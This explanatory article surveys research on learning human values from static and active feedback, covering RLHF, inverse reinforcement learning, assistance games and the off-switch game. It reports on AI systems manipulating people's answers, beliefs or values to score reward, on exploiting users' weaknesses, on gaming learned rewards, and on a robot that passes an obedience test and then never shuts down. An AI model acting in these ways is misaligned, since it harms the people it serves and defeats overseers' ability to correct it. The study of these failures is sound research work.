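# Static and Active Human Feedback for AI Systems

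## What is the difference between static and active feedback?

AI systems can learn what people want from human feedback, meaning the things people do, choose or say. All of that feedback may exist before the system starts to act, or it may arrive while the system is acting. For example, the developers of an assistant that orders dinner for a household might give it last year's restaurant receipts to base its orders on. Alternatively, the assistant might start without receipts and propose a meal each evening. Someone accepts or rejects the meal, sometimes with a reason, and the assistant takes that reaction into account in its next proposal.

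The receipts are static feedback, which is human data fixed before the system acts, so its actions cannot change the data. Even if the assistant ordered badly for a month, the receipts would stay the same. They also contain nothing about the Ethiopian restaurant that opened in March, or about the daughter who has since stopped eating meat. The evening reactions are active feedback, which is human input that the system receives or asks for while it acts or trains, and that can depend on its actions. The daughter can object to the chicken the first time it turns up. But what she says also depends on what the assistant proposed, when it did so, and how it worded the proposal.

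The distinction so far concerns when the data come in. How the system uses them is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. Suppose someone says "no onions tonight". An assistant that only leaves the onions out of tonight's meal is order-following, which means doing what a person literally asks without inferring the reason for it. Another assistant might use value inference, which means working out what people care about from their behaviour, choices or statements instead of taking these at face value. It might infer that somebody may have a bad stomach, and leave out the chilli oil too.

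Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe the same contrast for robots. When a person panics and hits the off switch, the robot could treat this only as an order to stop. Jeon and colleagues want it to infer as well that the person considered whatever it was about to do very bad, so that it avoids doing it next time. They also cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations. Someone who hoped for a great dinner may give a decent one a −1, so a robot should be careful about treating praise and blame simply as a score to maximise.

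Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of dinner assistant:

| | Static feedback (last year's receipts) | Active feedback (reactions at the table) |
|---|---|---|
| **Taken at face value** | Reorders the dishes that appear most often | Leaves out the onions tonight because someone asked, and puts them back tomorrow |
| **Read as evidence of values** | Infers from a run of quick, cheap weekday orders that the household is short of time, and picks a faster restaurant that nobody there has tried | After two rejected curries, asks whether the trouble is the heat or the price, and plans later meals around the answer |

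Inference does not require a live conversation, as the lower left cell shows. Jeon and colleagues point out that even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence of what someone wants, because somebody lined them up. The difference between the rows is a matter of degree, because every system that learns from people relies on a human model, the assumed link between a person's values and what that person does or says (statisticians call it the likelihood). Even reordering last year's favourites assumes that people bought what they wanted. The simplest human model is that people ask for exactly what they want, and a system relies on it when it takes requests at face value.

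### Reward functions, reward models and policies

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in situation $s$. A reward function scores outcomes, and researchers use it to represent a goal or a person's values. For example, it might give 9 to a hot meal that everybody eats and 2 to a cold one. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Nobody has written down the household's reward function, so the assistant relies on a reward model, which is a learned estimate of it. If the estimate is wrong, the search is just as efficient but leads to the wrong meals.

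Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed three algorithms for this problem, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. They found a difficulty that remains today, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ordering pizza every Friday fits a love of pizza, but it also fits a dislike of cooking combined with a pizzeria downstairs. A reward function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell preferred the reward function that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that learning a reward function has an advantage over copying what people do, because a reward function carries over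 to new circumstances. If a household moves to another city, for example, an estimate of what it likes still helps, while a list of its old orders is nearly useless.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method for fine-tuning large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Its starting point, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people like in an answer, so developers collect preferences as a proxy. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model to the picks, usually with a human model called Bradley–Terry:

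$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. On the right, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, people prefer each one half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt does not change it. The comparisons can therefore show which of two answers people prefer without showing whether either is good.

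The developers then train the language model to score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.) RLHF is a limited form of value inference. It allows for noise in people's choices, but the usual version doesn't account for a person who reliably picks the more flattering answer and would regret it on reflection.

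### The nearest technical terms

The terms "static" and "active" have no standard definitions. Some writers use "static" in a different sense, to describe an AI tied to what people want today rather than one that follows their wants as they change. The technical literature has several pairs of terms with similar meanings to "static" and "active".

The closest terms to "static" and "active" are "offline" and "online". *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses "offline" for a learner that gets a fixed dataset, logged under an earlier policy, and has no further contact with its environment. An online learner gathers data through its own actions. The paper divides RLHF the same way. Offline RLHF uses comparisons that people have already made. Online RLHF goes in rounds: the current model writes two answers, a person picks one, the choice is added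 to the dataset, and the policy is updated before the next round. In practice, much of RLHF falls between the two. Developers train on large batches of comparisons that stay fixed during training, and refresh them from time to time with the newer model's answers.

Offline and online learners should also treat uncertain options differently. An assistant that has only receipts cannot check a guess about the Ethiopian restaurant, so the standard advice is to be pessimistic and mark down any option that the data cover poorly. An assistant that will get the household's feedback can be optimistic and order from the restaurant once to find out whether they like it. Chen and colleagues describe an RLHF method that adds one term to the formula. The term steers an online learner towards reward estimates that imply high returns, and flipping its sign steers an offline learner away from them. *Towards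 Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that the dataset's coverage limits how efficient offline RLHF can be.

An active learner chooses what to ask, while a passive learner only watches. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes active learning in the original form of RLHF, where the system kept several predictors of people's preferences and asked about the comparisons on which the predictors disagreed most. Active feedback is broader than active learning because it also includes unsolicited complaints.

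Another distinction is between reward learning and assistance. A reward learner estimates the reward function and then optimises the estimate, usually in separate stages. An assistant, in the technical sense, does both at once, choosing helpful actions while still unsure of the goal. The standard model is the assistance game, in which a person and a system pursue the person's goal together but only the person knows it. This distinction does not fully match the one between static and active feedback, since a reward learner can also use active feedback, as in online RLHF.

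### The plan to infer first and optimise afterwards

In the early and middle 2010s, a common rough plan for giving a powerful AI system good goals was to collect a very large record of human behaviour, perhaps the whole internet, and use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function that represents human values. A system would then be trained to maximise that function. This plan made more sense at the time than it may now, because the most impressive systems were reinforcement learners such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. They could optimise a goal very well but had no model of what people prefer, so the goal had to come from somewhere else.

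Researchers also proposed several related ideas. According to *Value Learning*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should hold many candidate utility functions at once, each weighted by its probability given what the agent has observed. (A utility function plays much the same role as a reward function.) The AI researcher Rohin Shah later explained the most demanding version in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). A system that imitates people can at best match them, so ambitious value learning aims for a utility function that captures what people care about, which would let a more capable system do better by them than they could themselves. Shah presented this as a way to define good behaviour, assuming unlimited data and computing power, and set aside practical problems such as a system acting on its estimate before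 the estimate has settled. He also thought it was probably the wrong goal. To do better than people, a system needs a good account of the mistakes they make, and a record of their behaviour doesn't show which actions were mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raised two objections to watching people, learning their reward function and acting on it. The first is that a robot which observes people wanting coffee should not end up wanting coffee itself. It should want them to have theirs, which a designer can easily build in from the start. The second, more fundamental objection is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people do tasks efficiently, but someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps, and show the robot where the spare beans are and what to do if the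 pot has stood on the hotplate too long. The robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. A learner that only watches leaves no room for this kind of teaching and questioning, which was a large part of why researchers turned to interaction.

People may also not yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people learning by trial and error which of several options they liked, with an assistant that tried to help by watching their choices. With the correct human model, the assistant improved results for all four imperfect ways of learning that the researchers tested. When it instead assumed that people already knew their preferences and made only random slips, its help could leave them worse off than no help. The simulated people were very simple, but inverse reinforcement learning commonly makes the same assumption. It can fail in ordinary choices,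 such as when a household that has never tried Ethiopian food orders pizza without knowing which it would prefer.

The shift toward interaction did not go as its proponents had hoped, and by 2022 the default method was RLHF. RLHF is much cruder because nobody works alongside the system on a shared task, and the method doesn't account for people's doubts about their own preferences. Assistance games proved hard to apply to large models, though work on them continues, for instance in *AssistanceZero* (2025) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026).

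### Influence in both directions

People influence an AI system when they teach it, correct it or switch it off, and the system influences people when its actions change their answers, beliefs or values. Designers want people to have plenty of influence over the system, and active feedback is the natural way to give it to them. The drawback is that active feedback also lets the system influence people.

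Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that keeping a person in the loop is valuable because the person can repair a faulty reward function when the system finds a way to score well without doing what anyone intended. But if the system maximises its reward function while it is still learning that function from the person, the person's feedback becomes something to optimise. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the learner's choice of actions can shift the conclusion the process is expected to reach.

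Suppose the dinner assistant scores a point for every proposal the household accepts. It could score more by learning what they like. It could also wait until nine o'clock, when everybody is hungry enough to accept anything, which changes their answers but not their tastes. It could describe a greasy dish as light, which changes a belief. Or it could serve saltier food each month until the household comes to prefer it, which changes what they want. The last three are examples of an influence incentive, a situation in which a system scores higher by changing a person's answers, beliefs or values. The assistant could learn to wait until nine o'clock through ordinary trial and error, without any wish to deceive, because proposals made at that hour succeed.

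None of this can affect last year's receipts, because the record is fixed. For the same reason, the household cannot use them to tell the assistant that it has gone wrong. That protection ends if the record is updated. If the developers retrain the assistant every January on the previous year's receipts, then from the second January onwards it is learning from dinners that it chose itself.

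## How can a system infer values from data it did not ask for?

Even when no AI system has influenced the data, they contain only what people did, but an assistant needs to estimate what those people care about. The usual method is Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about what they value and updates those probabilities with every observation of their behaviour.

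### From choices to probabilities

Suppose a canteen offers cake and apples, and a system has a record of what one customer took. The system first needs some candidate reward functions. This example uses two: one gives cake a reward of 1 and an apple 0, and the other does the reverse. (Real systems usually consider a continuous range of candidates, such as every weighting of a few features, and have to approximate the calculation.) The system also needs a prior, which is the probability of each candidate before any data come in. Here, each candidate has a prior probability of 50%.

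Then it needs a human model. The most common one is the Boltzmann rule, which makes an option exponentially more likely the higher its reward:

$$P(\text{choice}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$$

To get probabilities, the system computes the exponential for every option and divides each by the total. The number $\beta$ (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If it is 0, the person chooses at random. If it is 1, the rule for two options is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF, so the person takes an option worth one unit more than the other about 73% of the time. If it is very large, the person almost always takes the best option, even if it is only slightly better.

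Now let $\beta$ be 1, and suppose the customer takes cake. This choice had a 73% chance if the customer prefers cake and a 27% chance if the customer prefers apples, so the odds that the customer prefers cake rise from even to about 2.7 to 1. Each further choice of cake multiplies the odds by 2.7, to about 7.4 to 1 after the second and about 20 to 1 after the third. The system then assigns a 95% probability to the customer preferring cake.

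That 95% depends on several things that nobody observed. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, three cakes would only get the system to 57%. With the original $\beta$ but a starting probability of 90% that the customer preferred apples, it would end at 69% for cake. Because $\beta$ is multiplied by the reward, a careless customer who loves cake looks the same as a careful one who slightly prefers it. The inference also depends on which options were available. On a day when the apples have run out, both candidates predict cake with certainty, so the choice is no evidence of a preference, but a system that assumes apples were available would still count it as evidence for cake.

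Jeon and colleagues give one justification for the Boltzmann rule, based on a person who settles for options that are good enough and so falls short of the best by some fixed amount on average. If nothing else is known about how the person chooses, the Boltzmann rule is the model with the fewest added assumptions, and a larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$. Under this rule, every mistake is random noise and worse mistakes are rarer, but many human mistakes don't fit that pattern.

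### What counts as a choice

The options in a canteen are obvious, but Jeon and colleagues apply the same calculation to behaviour that hardly looks like a choice. The designer then has to specify which options the person was choosing among, perhaps without thinking about it, and what each would mean for the robot's behaviour.

| Evidence | Options the person had | What a robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
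| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | This way is about as good as any other |
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The one the person picked is better |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The path after this push is better than the paths after other pushes |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Stopping here is better than what the robot was about to do |
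| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | People with the right values would probably have left it like this |

Requests can go into the same table, since a person who asks for one thing could have asked for another. Corrections and off-switch presses are active feedback for the robot they interrupt, but a log of them is static feedback for a robot that learns from it later. The log needs to include what the first robot was about to do, because otherwise nobody can tell what the person was trying to stop.

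The kind of feedback someone chooses to give is also evidence of what they value. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. When every available correction led through lava, switching it off was the sensible choice. A robot that took into account that the person also had the option of correcting it became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that considered only the off switch. The advantage depends on people choosing sensibly between kinds of feedback, and it disappeared when the simulated person chose at random.

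Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed an algorithm that infers a person's preferences from the state of a room she has been acting in. In their example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She had been walking around the room before the robot arrived, and the vase is still intact. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the paths Alice could have taken that would leave the room as it is now. If she didn't mind breaking vases, many of her likely paths would have broken this one, so the intact vase is evidence that she does mind. The room would look the same whether or not she cared about walking on the carpet, so the robot learns little about that preference.

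Shah and colleagues compared this method with two simpler safeguards, one that penalised any change to the room and one that penalised changes the robot couldn't undo. All three methods saved the vase, but only inference led the robot to pick apples without any instruction, because two apples were already in a basket. Inference also led it to put a battery into a toy train when its instructions mentioned only the door, while both safeguards treated using up the battery as damage. The method failed when the vase stood far from any path that Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it, while the simpler safeguards kept it safe. The experiments used small simulated environments where the robot knew how everything worked and the researchers had listed the relevant features by hand.

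In the more recent *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a robot gets a vague instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", and a few unlabelled videos of what someone did before. It looks for the preference that best fits the videos and the current situation, and acts on that. Each video may show several habits at once, so one video is not enough to tell which habit matters for the apple.

The toy train example shows a further difficulty. The robot saw that the train was running and that a battery was missing, and inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The second inference is implausible, but it fits the state of the room almost as well as the first.

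### Two explanations for the same behaviour

The canteen customer, choosing with a $\beta$ of 1, may value cake one unit above an apple. Or the customer may value an apple one unit above cake, but seeing the cake at the counter adds two units to its appeal. Both explanations put cake one unit ahead at the moment of choice and predict that the customer will choose it 73% of the time, so more observations of the same choice cannot distinguish them. The difference matters because an assistant should put cake on the table for someone who likes it, but keep it out of sight for someone who is trying to resist it.

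In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. They prove that some planner connects any behaviour to any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function without an assumption about the planner.

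Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about personal archives. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, any method that uses only the archive must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive gets.

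Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, known as Occam's razor, does not reliably exclude absurd explanations of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, it is very simple to suppose that the customer values nothing and takes cake by rote, or that they value doing exactly what they do and are perfect at it. Programs for these explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to produce anyway. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite version, in which the person wants the reverse and chooses whatever they want least. The two reversals lead to the same behaviour and add almost nothing to the program.

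The other half of the argument is weaker. The conclusion that simplicity leads a system astray also requires the sensible explanation to be more complicated than the absurd ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They point out that a sensible explanation would have to cover a lot, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

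But an explanation can be long and still be the shortest one available. The most compact way to generate a person's behaviour may well involve that person's real values and biases. One could make a similar argument against physics, where a theory can always have "laws" that just list everything that happens, yet physicists still find simplicity very useful. The objection seems fair against the absurd explanations, but it doesn't rule out the mirror images. It also doesn't help much in the canteen example, where liking cake and being tempted by it are both simple explanations.

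### How far modest assumptions go

A single assumption, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, rules out the mirror images. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, would let a system infer the rest from enough data. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Behaviour alone cannot explain that agreement, so people must already share some assumptions.

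Experiments in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) support this view. Participants saw an agent choose a donut store more often than the alternative. They took into account how the agent planned and inferred what it would prefer without the pull of an immediate reward, rather than simply concluding that it liked the donut store best.

In the canteen, a modest assumption would be that cake tempts the customer only when it is in sight. Orders placed a day ahead would then show which explanation is right, because a customer who likes cake would still order it 73% of the time, while one who gives in at the counter would order the apple 73% of the time. This inference depends on the assumption, since without it the customer could have some other bias that affects only advance orders.

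A person's bias can even help a system infer their values, if the system knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever they value, so the system can't learn from their behaviour which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

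Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from decisions that people make over time. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they deal with it by adding assumptions, such as that people's expectations about the future are accurate. Predictions about behaviour in new circumstances can be sensitive to these assumptions, but the paper also describes earlier work showing that some important predictions are the same under any of them. A system may therefore not need the true reward function for every purpose. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes more optimistically, from a study of social preferences, that researchers can recover the values behind a choice in fine detail, with reliable estimates of uncertainty. However, its method still needs a model of how people turn values into choices, which is what is in dispute.

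Even a very good model of how a person learns and chooses may not let a system infer why they made their choices. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a person who learns from experience which option is best, and a system that sees the person's choices but not how they turn out. Suppose a restaurant is good 80% of the time, but a customer notices only half of the good meals. This customer behaves exactly like an unbiased customer of a restaurant that is good 40% of the time. The first customer would benefit from hearing that the food is better than it seems, while the second needs a better restaurant. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method using only the choices can do better than guessing between the two, even if it knows exactly how both customers learn and choose.

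The proof covers biases that stay fixed. Confirmation bias depends on what a person already believes, because the person discounts evidence that contradicts it. It is still unknown whether a system could detect this bias by observation alone. Biechy and colleagues show that a system could detect it by intervening, for instance by making a favourite option fail several times in a row.

### People who are still learning what they like

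The Boltzmann rule, in its usual form, assumes that people already know how much they like each option. The simulated people in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* have to find out. They choose among four options, each of which pays 1 or 0 with a fixed probability that they don't know at the start. The researchers simulated five ways of learning. In each case, a system watched five choices, without seeing the payoffs, and estimated how good each option was. When the system assumed that the person already knew the best option, in three of the five cases its estimates were worse than they would have been with no data. When it had the right model of how the person was learning, its estimates were better than with no data in all five cases, though only slightly in two.

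The researchers then let the system help. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggested an option, the system chose which option to use, and only the person saw the payoff. The table shows how much the total payoff changed compared with no help.

| How the simulated person learns | The system knows how the person learns | The system assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
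| Stays after a payoff, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Wrong assumptions can cut a person's learning short. Someone who tries pizza first and is content will keep suggesting pizza. A system that treats this as a settled preference will keep ordering it, so neither the person nor the system learns about the other restaurants. In one variant, the system could act before the person did. A system that correctly modeled the person as still learning began by trying the options on their behalf, then watched what they chose, and then kept to the option that seemed best.

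The person who stays with an option after a payoff and switches after none gained the most. This is a poor way to learn alone, but the system can tell from each suggestion whether the last choice paid off, so it effectively sees the payoffs too. The human model doesn't have to be exactly right, since a system that assumed everybody usually picks the best option so far helped all four imperfect learners. But a person who really does usually pick the best option so far benefited only when the system modelled them correctly, and every other assumption made things worse. Because the simulated people were so simple, the results are better evidence of how sensitive inference is to the human model than of which model fits real people.

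*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can learn from someone who is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person's choices get close to the best ones on average over time, it can predict the best option well by guessing whatever the person chose last, but it isn't guaranteed to learn how much better that option is than the others. It can learn more if the person keeps making Boltzmann-style slips while getting to know the options, because how often each slip happens reveals the size of the rewards. If the canteen customer never took an apple, the record would not show whether the customer finds apples slightly worse than cake or can't stand them.

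A system can't always infer people's values correctly by waiting for them to finish learning. Biechy and colleagues prove that in their model, a person with confirmation bias has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever, because they interpret each disappointment as a success. An observer would see this as a stable preference for that option.

### Means mistaken for ends

People also choose things as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she is eating them for her health and would love ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

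A common method for learning rewards from comparisons cannot separate these cases. It assumes that people judge a short piece of behaviour only by the rewards within it, but people also consider where it leaves them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this while comparing single steps, the method learns the wrong rewards even from unlimited data. It learns the value of each situation, which is all the reward the person expects to follow from it, and treats that as the reward for being there. With longer pieces of behaviour, it learns a mixture of the two.

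Giving a system some credit for useful steps can go very badly, though it may seem harmless because the system would then work towards the goal much as a person would. Marklund and colleagues show this with a model of three situations, which are like an ordinary day with a reward of 0, a day in an airport queue with −1, and a day on holiday with 100. On an ordinary day, a family's attempt to get away has a 1% chance of success. If it succeeds, the family spends a day in the queue, then a day on holiday, and then returns to ordinary days. A family that always tries to get away earns an average reward of about 0.97 a day.

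Suppose the learned reward function is right about everything except the queue, which it scores at +5 because people keep choosing to join it. Going on holiday as often as possible now scores about 1.03 a day, while staying in the queue forever scores 5. A system that maximises the learned reward will keep the family in the queue, where their true reward is −1 a day, the worst average possible in this model.

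The trouble arises when people can rarely reach the goal but can easily repeat or prolong a step towards it. Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward function had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that repeatedly gets patients to resist an urge for one minute but never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would stop coming. They prove their theorems about severe harm only for the model with three situations, and they expect real learned rewards to be a messier mixture. The game makes it plausible that the problem extends beyond that model, but doesn't show how common it is.

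### When a system learns people's weaknesses

All these failures seem to call for a better model of people, including their biases, but a system can also use what it knows about those biases against them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Features that users value, such as the story, and tricks, such as cliffhangers, are equally effective at keeping them watching, but only the features they value make them better off.

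Gorman and Armstrong tested a video recommender that knew users' values and weaknesses. Users finished about 77% of its videos but ended up at −2.4 on a scale where 0 means they would have done just as well to spend the time on something else. With a recommender that always picked the video the user would value most, users finished only about 46% of the videos but ended up at about +3. Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that began with partial knowledge. The one that began with only the users' values did the least harm, but it became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched.

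Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases and then deducing values from behaviour. This is hard to do with static data, because inferring values from behaviour requires assuming something about biases. The size of the harm also depends partly on the set-up, in which tricks never give users anything they value. The recommender that left users at +3 was as well informed as the one that left them at −2.4, so the harm came from rewarding finished videos, which made it useful to exploit people's weaknesses.

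## Should a system follow orders or act on the values it infers?

People sometimes give orders they would not give if they thought again. A system with a good estimate of what they care about could serve them better by doing something else. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when this is true. It models the problem as an assistance game in which a person orders a robot to take some action at each step, and the robot chooses whether to obey. The robot knows that the reward is a weighted sum of certain features of each action, but it must infer the weights from the orders. The person's orders follow the Boltzmann rule.

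Milli and colleagues compare an order-following robot with one that always takes the best action under its current estimate of the weights. A robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns, on average, than it would by following every order.

### Why the gain requires disobedience

Suppose a curry is worth 1 to a household and a pizza 0, and whoever places the order picks curry 73% of the time. An assistant that follows orders earns an average of 0.73 per meal. An assistant that has learned what the household prefers brings curry every time and earns 1. Its autonomy advantage is 0.27, and its obedience is 73%. All of the gain comes from the evenings when it ignores the order, because the two assistants bring the same meal on the others.

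Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person makes mistakes, a robot with the right model of the person can outperform one that follows orders. It does this by acting on the average of all the weights it considers possible, each counted by its probability. If the person never makes mistakes, the best robot follows every order. As orders accumulate, the inferring robot comes to obey only those that are best for the person. People who make more mistakes eventually gain the most, because the robot has more to correct, but the gain takes longer because their orders are weaker evidence.

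In most of the analysis, each step is independent of the one before, so the robot's actions have no lasting consequences and wrongly ignoring an order loses only one step's reward. This assumption is reasonable for an order about dinner, but poorly suited to an order to stop doing something irreversible.

### How soon to overrule people

Inference methods differ most in how they treat the first few orders. For example, the canteen system starts out 90% sure that the customer prefers apples to cake, again with a reliability number $\beta$ of 1. After one order for cake, it puts the probability that the customer prefers cake at only 23%, so it serves an apple. After the second order, the probability is 45% and it serves another apple, so the customer gets cake only after the third order.

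A maximum likelihood estimate ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable, so a system that uses it serves cake at the first request. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using this estimate obeys the first order whenever any other inferring robot would, and refuses only if no weights could make that order the best choice. They have to cap the size of the weights because, after a single order, larger weights always fit slightly better. The robot still becomes less obedient as it learns.

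The same estimate also works when the system misjudges how careful the person is. If $\beta$ is set to 0.1 when it should be 1, the system with the 90% prior would now refuse to serve cake until the 22nd order for it, while the maximum likelihood system would still serve it at once. A wrong $\beta$ scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the ranking of the options stays the same. This helps only when the system misjudges the amount of random error, and doesn't correct for a customer who reliably orders whatever is most tempting.

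### When the list of features is wrong

A robot can also be wrong about which features matter. Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten available actions. Robots with extra features were more obedient than they would have been with the right features, but they still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than if they had followed orders.

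For example, a dinner assistant might keep track of spice and price but not of meat. When the daughter who has stopped eating meat orders the lentil curry, which costs more than the chicken and is just as spicy, the assistant treats her order as a careless mistake and sends the chicken. She can't solve this by ordering lentils more often. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) restates the result that a robot with an incomplete model of someone's preferences will always have some probability of choosing badly. It therefore seems much safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

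Milli and colleagues propose testing for missing features by looking for orders that make no sense under the robot's list of features. Suppose the list contains only price, and three dishes cost 8, 12 and 16 euros. Someone who cares only about price would order the cheapest dish, or possibly the most expensive, but never the middle one. An order for the 12-euro dish is therefore a sign that something else matters to them.

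In the test, the robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the experiment. For each order, it checks whether a maximum likelihood robot that had seen only that order would have obeyed it. If the list of features is complete, the check should nearly always pass. If it fails too often, the robot keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

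The test can't catch an error that doesn't affect the robot's predictions of the person's orders. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original assistance game), describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It gives both the same label and, when left to choose, always carries out the bad one. During the trial period the person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot predicts every order correctly. It passes the test and does the bad action from then on, so if the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down again.

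Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a robot could have a reason of its own to let people switch it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person may be positive or negative. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

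*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells a numerical example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it immediately is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel and says yes, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Giving Alice a veto gains 8 because she uses it only when the booking would have been bad for her.

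Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The robot therefore needs no separate rule telling it to obey, provided the person's decision depends on how good the action is. A switch that lightning might trip at random gives the robot no reason to wait. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study people of limited rationality and again find that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

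When people make mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against theirs. If its belief about the action's value $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

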